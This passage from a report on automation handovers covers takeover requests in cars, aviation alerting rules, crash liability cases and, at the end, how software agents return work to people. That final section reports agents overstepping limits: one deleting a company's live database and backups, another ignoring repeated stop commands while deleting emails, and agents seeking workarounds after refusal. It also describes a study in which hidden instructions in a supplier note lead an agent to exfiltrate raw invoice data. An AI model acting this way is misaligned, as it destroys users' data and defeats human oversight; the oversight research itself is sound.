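The Act softens this result. If something the car did before the takeover leads to an offence afterwards, the driver is not guilty as long as their own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Suppose the car had drawn level with the lorry, leaving no room, and the driver clips the lorry a second after taking the wheel. The information the car had given the driver would presumably be one of the circumstances. A driver who heard "lorry on left" and steered left would be harder to defend than one who heard only a beep.

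The end of the period matters a great deal to the driver. The Act requires an alert at that point, but doesn't expressly require the car to indicate in advance how long the period is. A car could meet that requirement and still leave the driver guessing how much time remained. Regulation 157 has the same gap, since the stronger warning after four seconds signals urgency but needn't include a countdown.

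One of the Act's new offences also depends on what the driver knows. A user-in-charge can be guilty if, when they switched the automation on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's condition made this dangerous. Someone who doesn't know that the car steers by camera may not realise that a cracked, dirty windscreen matters. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify how to switch a feature on and off, and the places and circumstances in which the car can safely drive itself. This information could help teach drivers the limits, but the official text would need to be rewritten in a form they will remember.

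These protections are mostly for future drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but its commencement details show that the definition of a user-in-charge was not in force then, and the online text still marks some provisions as prospective. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Germany: a duty to notice

German law has regulated Level 3 driving since 2017. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), summarises the duties in the Road Traffic Act. The car must be able to recognise when a person needs to drive and to tell the driver so "with sufficient time in reserve", by light, sound, touch or another signal the driver can perceive. It must also point out any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description of the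 system. Again, the law does not require the car to explain why the driver must take over.

The driver may turn away from the traffic while the car drives, but has to stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the system asks them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

Parliament never specified how many seconds the time in reserve must last. Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law did not define a timely request. In practice, Regulation 157 now provides the figure of ten seconds for the lane-keeping systems it covers, although a court could still ask whether the time was sufficient in a particular case.

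The duty to notice matters because it can apply to a silent handover. Suppose the software mistakes the cones for the edge of the lane and gives no warning. The law lets the driver read, so it can hardly require them to spot every cone. But if the car brakes hard for no apparent reason, or other drivers sound their horns, the driver may have to look up, decide whether the system is still working within its limits, and take over if it isn't.

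A driver can make that decision only if they know the system's limits. Repeated explanations of a limit make it easier for the driver to meet the duty and could help them avoid an accident. But if an accident happens, the driver may find it harder to argue in their defence that the problem wasn't obvious.

German law also treats someone who uses the automation as the driver, even while the car is steering. A driver can be liable for damage unless they show that they took proper care, and the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault. Injured people can therefore usually get compensation from the insurer without first establishing whether a takeover request was clear enough.

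The Act's wording is changing. The government wanted to replace "highly or fully automated driving" with "automated driving" to match international usage. Parliament passed the amending law in March 2026, and the upper house approved it on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

### China, and cars that the driver must supervise

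China gives the takeover request even more legal weight. Under the 2025 rules that City News Service describes, a driver who fails to respond to a request becomes liable, so drivers could be held responsible even if they didn't hear or understand it.

China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027, and its rules on notifying and training users may then reduce that risk. China also published a draft revision of its traffic law in August 2026, so drivers' duties there may change again.

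Level 2 systems fall under a different UN rule, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has applied since September 2024. It covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible for driving throughout, so in law there is no handover.

### From duty to information

Each legal duty requires the driver to know something at a particular time. The roadworks example includes three such duties.

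| The driver's duty | What they need to know | When they need it | At the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over on request | That the car is asking, and by when they must respond | At the request | "Take over", by sound, sight and vibration, with the seconds remaining |
| Notice an obvious problem without a request | What the system can and can't do | Before the journey, or after an earlier handover | "Car can't steer without lane markings" |
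| Drive lawfully after taking over | The local traffic rule and the immediate hazard | At the request or just before it | "Limit 60, lorry on left" |

The laws above deal best with the duty to respond. They require a signal the driver can perceive and enough time to act on it, though the driver might not learn the exact deadline.

They rely mostly on manuals, system descriptions and training to support the duty to notice problems. Matsuo and colleagues' experiment suggests these may not be enough, since most of the drivers who had read a manual but heard only requests without explanations did not take over in time when a request failed.

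Drivers get the least help with the duty to drive lawfully. At the cones, the speed limit may have dropped from 100 to 60 km/h while the driver was reading, and the driver may have missed the sign. The car has to obey traffic rules while it is driving, so it should normally have the current limit in its data, but Regulation 157 doesn't require it to give the driver that limit with the takeover request.

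The table also gives a legal reason to put the hazard first in a six-word message, which is that the driver must drive lawfully as soon as they take over. "Lane markings end ahead" would instead help them meet the duty to notice next time.

### What aviation law adds

Aircraft rules require alerts to do much more. Europe's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, known as CS-25, bind manufacturers seeking approval for a design. Specification 25.1322 requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what, if anything, to do about it. The crew must be able to notice and understand the alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts appear together.

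The same specification sorts alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, much like the takeover request in a car. Unlike the specification, Regulation 157 does not require an alert to help the person identify the problem.

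When an autopilot disconnects, Specification 25.1329 requires a visual and audible warning to each pilot that is timely and distinct from every other cockpit warning. This rule requires only an alert, like a takeover request without a trigger cue. The general alerting rule adds that the crew must be able to identify the condition behind the alert.

The display on Air France 447 listed the lost functions but not the unreliable airspeed behind them. Such a display would be hard to reconcile with the present wording of 25.1322, but regulators certified the aircraft, an A330, in the 1990s, before that wording existed.

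Specification 25.1302 covers behaviour as well as messages. Any equipment behaviour that matters for operating the aircraft must be predictable and unambiguous to the crew, and the equipment must let them intervene in a way that suits the task. Unpredictable behaviour was the difficulty at Bangalore, where selecting a lower altitude also put the aircraft into a descent with idle engines. A designer can meet such a rule by removing the surprising behaviour, which also leaves less to explain.

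These rules suit pilots better than they would suit motorists, because an airliner has two trained pilots with written procedures and usually more than ten seconds to respond. Even so, an alert can be as short as "Airspeed unreliable" and still meet the requirement to help the person identify the condition and choose a response.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has gone further in its guidance on machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, it defines explainability partly by the relevance, detail and timing of what the person receives. A company that seeks approval should decide which outputs need an explanation, and then design each explanation around these objectives:

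- **Relevance:** the person can use the explanation to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate.
- **Detail:** it suits the task, the situation and the person's expertise.
- **Timing:** it takes account of how urgent the situation is, what the person needs and how the explanation will affect the operation.
- **Access:** the person can ask for an explanation, or for more of one, when they need it.
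- **Validity:** the company makes sure that the explanation is correct.

These objectives are non-binding guidance, but they are the closest any regulator comes to addressing this subject. They also show that a regulator can require a manufacturer to justify a message's timing and relevance without writing the message itself.

The objective on relevance needs adapting for a handover because it is written for someone who is judging a decision, like the deck officers in Jose and colleagues' study. The driver at the roadworks can't usefully reject the car's decision to stop driving. They need to decide what to do next, so the lorry is relevant.

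### The EU AI Act and its limits

The European Union's AI Act addresses the explanations that car rules leave out. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

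Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. This would give an overseer much of what the duty to notice requires. But the article is about a person who decides to intervene, and it has no rule for when the system itself hands over control and no time limit within which the person must understand why.

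Neither article applies directly to cars. Article 2 exempts AI in products that certain older EU laws already regulate, including motor vehicles, civil aircraft and marine equipment, from most of the Act's requirements. The European Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Articles 13 and 14 could therefore influence future European car rules, but a driver can't currently use them to demand an explanation of the car's decisions.

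Article 13 would be a poor fit for private motorists in any case, because it is written for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The articles are more relevant to a company that uses high-risk software to rank job applicants and has an employee check the results.

The Act originally set these requirements to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus" package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

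### Should the law require a reason?

Set side by side, the rules divide fairly clearly between cars and aircraft:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the person have to get a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | No. Explanatory text is optional. |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, with some provisions not yet in force | No, though detailed conditions could add one. |
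| Germany's Road Traffic Act | In force, with new terminology approved | No. |
| CS-25 alerting rules for aircraft | In force | In effect, yes. The alert has to help the crew identify the condition. |
| EASA's machine-learning objectives | Guidance | Yes, for outputs where the company finds a need. |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not directly applicable to cars, aircraft or marine equipment | Partly. The articles require interpretable output and information on limits. |

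The argument for requiring cars to explain a handover starts from the duties drivers already have. It seems unfair to hold someone to the standard of a careful and competent driver from the moment they touch the wheel if the car doesn't tell them about a hazard that it has detected and they haven't. German law goes further and expects drivers to recognise some of the system's limits without being prompted, which they will do better if they have learned those limits from earlier handovers.

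The extra burden on carmakers would be fairly small, because they already have to declare the types of situation that lead to a handover, and the car has to record a category for each request. A useful cue would need more specific categories, since "unplanned event" is too vague to help a driver, but the detector that triggered the request will often have supplied them.

The main objection to giving a reason is that it delays action, as the word "Fog" did in Walch and colleagues' experiment. Written text also draws the driver's eyes to the dashboard when they should be on the road. Regulation 157 requires the system to check whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, so it would be odd for it to also require a paragraph on a screen.

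A legal requirement could also make messages longer than safety justifies. A carmaker that worries about lawsuits has a reason to mention every possible hazard, and perhaps to add that the driver is now responsible. The driver would then have to find the lorry in a list of hazards. If the duty to explain is vague, the company's lawyers might think the fullest message gives the best legal protection.

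The delay is a strong objection to long messages and to any design that makes the driver listen before acting. It is a weaker objection to a few words that accompany the alert. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, information about a nearby vehicle delayed drivers very little and led to smoother driving. But those drivers got the information from pictures and vibrations, and no comparable experiment has tested a legally required cue on ordinary motorists.

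A harder problem is what the car should say when it doesn't know why it is handing over control. A law that demanded a specific cause would push the carmaker to guess, so the law would need to accept "unknown problem ahead" as an answer. It would also need to let the car omit even that message when the driver has too little time to hear it.

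## What explanation is needed afterwards to decide who was responsible?

Suppose the driver at the roadworks takes the wheel, steers left and hits the lorry. If the lorry driver sues, the court has to reconstruct about ten seconds of driving. Whether the driver was at fault depends partly on what information the car gave and when. The court also needs to know what the car detected, decided and did, because that helps establish what caused the crash. The driver had only a few words to go on, but experts may spend months working out the cause.

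### What a court has to establish

To win a negligence claim against a driver, an injured person must prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. A claim against the carmaker usually relies on product liability. The claimant argues that the design was defective, that this car was built with a fault, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. According to National Law Review, the driver and the maker may both face liability for the same handover if a Level 3 takeover request comes too late or the driver doesn't respond.

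Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, to lawyers, consider which explanations a court could use. They separate an explanation of the accident itself from a "second-order" explanation, which covers what the system told the user before and during the event. Applied to the roadworks, their analysis looks roughly like this:

| What the claimant has to prove | Explanation that helps | At the roadworks |
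|---|---|---|
| The driver breached a duty | What the car told the driver, when, and whether the driver could override it | "Lorry on left" ended four seconds before the driver steered left |
| The car was defective | Sensor faults, gaps in training or testing, and failure rates across the fleet | This model often loses the lane edge near cones |
| The maker failed to warn | What the manual, the training and the display told the driver | The manual never mentioned roadworks |
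| The breach or defect caused the crash | What happened, and what would have happened otherwise | With an earlier request, the driver would have braked behind the lorry |

Many technical explanations fit none of these rows well. A picture showing which parts of the camera image influenced the software may help an engineer, but it doesn't show whether the maker should have tested the car at more roadworks. Counterfactual methods, such as replaying the scene with one change, seem closer to what a court needs to decide causation. But Buiten and colleagues warn that current methods don't satisfactorily distinguish causes from correlations.

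A court may also be able to decide a case without a full account of the software, by asking whether the maker tested the system for the conditions and marketed it responsibly. Buiten and colleagues don't want a maker to escape liability by arguing that nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did. Their paper is a research proposal, and they haven't tried these explanations on judges or lawyers.

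### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The accident report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives an unusually detailed record of what the software did:

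| Time before impact | What the software did | What it told the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Nothing |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Nothing |
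| 0.2 s | Planned a gradual slowdown | Sounded an alert |

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

The later reconstruction explains why the software failed. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms. If the software still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It relied on the operator to intervene, but gave no alert when the delay began.

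These facts matter for judging Uber's design, but they don't excuse the operator, whose job was to watch the road whether or not the car gave an alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

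Different software could also have prevented the death. Uber told investigators that its revised system would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber ran that comparison itself, but even if it is right, it doesn't contradict the finding about the operator. Changing either the operator's behaviour or the software could have prevented the crash, so identifying one cause doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

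An alert at the start of the braking delay would probably have come too late for someone looking at a phone, because 1.2 seconds is less than half the average takeover time. To be useful, the alert would have had to come earlier, while the software was still reclassifying the object it had detected. "Unknown object ahead" would have been accurate then, but issuing such alerts would risk frequent false alarms.

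Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminally charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

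Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes which warnings the car gave him. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the display warned him that cruise control would not brake, because he was overriding its speed limit with the accelerator. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn him about any of them. About 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was some 46 metres from the Tahoe, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert that did not give the cause. McGee was looking down at the time.

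McGee's understanding of the system became evidence. He accepted that he was responsible for driving and knew that the car would not stop at stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn him, because everyone knows that driving without watching the road is dangerous. The court considered the narrower danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and held that a jury could find this danger wasn't obvious.

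The court also distinguished an instruction from a warning. The display showed McGee instructions to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what could happen if he failed to. Under Florida law, a warning should mention the significant danger, such as serious injury or death. The owner's manual included such warnings, but McGee hadn't read it. That would normally defeat a claim that the manual's warnings were inadequate, because the wording of a warning he hadn't read couldn't have caused the injury. But the plaintiffs argued that the electronic manual was hard to access, and the court left that question to the jury.

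By this reasoning, a takeover message alone would not meet a carmaker's duty to warn. "Lane closed, lorry on left" shows the driver where the danger is, but is too short to describe the consequences of relying on the automation. The carmaker would have to give that warning earlier, in a form drivers are likely to read or hear.

In June 2025 the court dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let those of design defect and failure to warn go to trial. In August the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, as Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. It put compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was therefore:

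0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car at the time could have prevented it. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court, which Tesla asked in November to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety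 (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The jury gave a single percentage for Tesla's share, so nobody can tell how much the missing alert counted compared with Autopilot's design or Tesla's description of it. The verdict also concerns a driver who had to supervise the car. A Level 3 driver who was legally reading a book would have a stronger argument that the car should have alerted them.

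### Logs, and automation that switches off before impact

Both cases depended on data from the car, which the company usually controls. In Benavides, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding or destroying crash data. In its motion, Tesla noted that the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and objected that the jury heard about the dispute anyway. A gap in the records can therefore hurt the company too.

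The logs may also show that the driver caused the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla Model 3 hit a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. McGee had also overridden part of Autopilot, but the parties agreed that he had pressed the pedal no more than 20 percent and that the system remained engaged to some degree. They disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was still available. A log that records only "driver override" would make these two crashes look more alike than they were.

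The same problem arises when automation switches off just before a crash. A record of Autopilot's state at the moment of impact would show McGee's car as manually driven, although Autopilot had been steering less than two seconds earlier. Crash-reporting rules in the United States avoid this because they are based on whether the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Thirty seconds is also a sensible period for a log to cover, although showing that a system was active doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

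In China, responsibility could come to depend on when the automated system disengaged. Under the draft traffic law of August 2026, the manufacturer or importer would answer for traffic offences committed while an automated driving system is active. Yicai (2026) reports that the industry expects regulators will need to clarify what happens when the system disengages moments before an accident.

China's Supreme People's Court has already issued an opinion on civil claims involving AI, which covers crashes with both automated driving and driver assistance. In Legal Daily (2026), the lawyer Tian Yongwei explains its four main rules:

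- Ordinary traffic law decides who pays after a crash.
- The maker or seller is liable if a defect in the car caused the crash.
- If a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's own fault combine to cause the harm, the injured person can claim against both.
- A maker or seller can be liable to consumers for misleading claims about what the system can do.

The third rule fits many failed handovers. In Tian's example, a driver falls asleep with their hands off the wheel and the system fails to sound an alarm. The court would divide the damages according to each side's fault and contribution. The civil code article behind this rule splits them equally if the shares can't be determined, so a missing log could cost either side a lot of money.

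Qi Ming, a legal specialist at the carmaker Geely, advises drivers to save their dashcam video after a crash and promptly tell the manufacturer that driver assistance was involved. Qi also advises them to ask the company to preserve the system logs, the activation status and the record of takeover requests. If the company doesn't cooperate, the driver can ask the authorities or a court to order it to hand over the data. This advice is practical but demanding for someone who has just been in a crash.

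### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) traces this pattern in accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

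The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Uber had designed a system that relied on one person's constant attention, had removed the second operator from its cars and had rarely checked whether operators were watching the road. But the operator had several seconds to act and was watching television. A better example would be an attentive driver who gets a takeover request two seconds before a collision, fails to prevent it, and is then told that the car handed over control in time.

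People may be inclined to blame the driver more than the automated car when both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars.

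The Benavides jury assigned twice as much responsibility to the driver as to Tesla, but it was not lenient with the company, awarding $200 million in punitive damages against it. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions may judge differently from people who read a short description of a crash.

Operators' views of their own responsibility depend on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone in a task much like Gundappa and colleagues', with six possible actions in each situation. An AI system left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

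People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they knew less about the situation and had less influence on the crash. Responses did not differ significantly between people with two actions and those with six. People could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, so this option apparently didn't feel like a real choice.

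Restricting people to one action also made them faster and more accurate, so designers face a trade-off. A takeover message such as "brake now" may bring the same benefits, but a driver who follows it decides less than one who hears "lorry on left" and chooses to brake. However, Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, and a court could still hold a driver liable even if the driver felt they had no choice.

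### Putting a number on human responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. The measure uses entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, then:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

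This gives 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The person's responsibility is then the share of the uncertainty that remains after one knows what the automation did:

responsibility = uncertainty about the outcome, given the automation's output ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

Imagine a car that recommends braking in half of its handovers and changing lane in the other half. Whichever it recommends, the driver follows the advice 90 percent of the time. Overall the driver brakes in half of the handovers, so the total uncertainty is 1. Once we know the recommendation, the uncertainty falls to:

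−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The driver's responsibility is therefore 0.47 ÷ 1, or 47 percent. Different drivers would get different scores:

| How often the driver follows the advice | Driver's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% (the advice makes no difference) | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to weapon systems in which a person makes the final decision whether to attack a target. In their example, if the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, a rational person relies on it so heavily that their responsibility falls below 20 percent. A person who makes the final decision may therefore have little influence on it.

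The measure shouldn't be used to decide who pays for a particular crash. It averages over many events, ignores how much time the person had, and doesn't show whether they chose well, so a driver who tossed a coin at every handover would score 100 percent. It could be more useful before a car goes on sale, because if drivers almost always do what the car recommends, the maker can hardly describe them as an independent safeguard.

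For a single accident, Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that asks how many other things would have to change before the person's action made the difference:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of changes + 1)

In Tempe, an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash with no other changes, so the operator scores 1. If Uber was right about its revised software, the original software also scores 1. The scores don't add up to 100 percent because each failure was necessary for the crash. By contrast, the jury in Benavides had to judge how badly McGee and Tesla had each behaved in order to divide fault between them.

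### Can an explanation shift the blame?

A carmaker could use an explanation to make a late handover look fair. Suppose the car announces "Lane closed, lorry on left" and hits the lorry one second after the message ends. The maker could argue that the driver knew where the lorry was and steered into it anyway. The message would make the driver look more careless, even though it did little to help them avoid the crash.

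The exact times are the best answer to that argument. The message takes about two seconds to say, so the driver had about three seconds from its first word to the collision. The average driver in the experiments would only just have touched the controls by then, and many would have needed longer. If the message had ended six seconds before the collision, the driver would have had time to check the mirror and brake, and steering left would be much harder to excuse. Both cases would look the same in a record that shows only that the car gave a warning.

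A good record can therefore protect the driver. Under Britain's Act, for example, a court would have to consider the circumstances of the takeover. It would be useful evidence if a log showed that the car had detected the lorry for five seconds but alerted the driver to it only at the end. Without a log, the driver would have to rely on their memory of a few frightening seconds.

To help decide who was responsible, the record has to include the exact words of the car's message, when it started and ended, and the driver's first control input. It should also show what the car had detected but left out of the message, because the driver may have had no other way to learn it. Even then, the record can prove only that the car played the message. A driver with the window open or a child shouting in the back may not have heard it.

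The maker and the driver also both need access to the record. If the maker can search every log while the driver gets only "takeover request issued", recording the explanation will mostly help the maker.

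## How should a software agent explain unfinished work it returns to a person?

A software agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as changing code, booking travel on the web or answering customers. It can return work to a person when it pauses to ask for approval, when it fails and stops, or when the user interrupts it. An agent that answers customers may also pass a conversation to a member of staff.

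The user usually has more time than the driver at the roadworks, because a paused agent can wait while they read. But the driver can see the cones and the lorry by looking up, while the state of a half-finished software task is spread across files, logs and messages that the user may never have opened. The user may also have missed hours of work, compared with the driver's few minutes of road, and some of that work may be impossible to undo.

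### Control that comes back too late

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent was taking the lead, with little user involvement between steps.

A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment for a company called PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also allowed it to delete live data. Nine seconds would be a fairly generous amount of time for a driver to take over a car, but here the agent didn't ask anyone to take over, and no explanation afterwards could have brought the data back.

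In another 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the agent or transfer control and failed. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting emails from an inbox and used a phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. The agent continued until the director reached a computer and ended the process. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. An Australian telecoms company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it.

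These counts come from public reports, so they can't measure how often agents fail in this way. But the reports show that an explanation sometimes has to come before the action, while the person can still refuse it.

Even when an agent stops successfully, the user may not know what it did. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that designers must decide what happens to actions already in progress. The agent might abort at once, finish the current step or reverse recent ones. Because "stopped" could mean any of these, the agent should list the last action it completed and any it left half done.

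### What to show before an action

Many agents ask for approval before they act, but their requests often explain very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving it allows any code in the script to run.

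That study covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people keep approving but stop paying close attention.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

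*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so an agent shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust. The study also suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. It describes how agents look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal, which is annoying if the user objected to the purpose rather than the particular command. A prompt could therefore let the user give a reason for refusing.

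*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what a prompt should contain. In its main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

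Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
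| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, according to the statement, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The person still had to decide whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the statement over the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people with the statement made as many mistakes as people with the log (7 out of 30). The statements in the experiment were correct, but in a separate test the researchers' monitoring software detected only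 89.2 percent of violations.

The experiment didn't test approval fatigue, because the session lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were bad. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. At 33 seconds each, those 200 decisions would take 110 minutes, so a good prompt is practical only if the agent asks rarely. It makes sense to reserve these prompts for actions that the user can't reverse or that affect other people.

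### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi start from the fact that an agent's user has two jobs, doing their own work and supervising the agent. They argue that the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts. The user also gets less practice at the underlying task and becomes less able to judge the agent's work. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation and the out-of-the-loop problem applied to office work.

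Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer would have even less information for checking the work.

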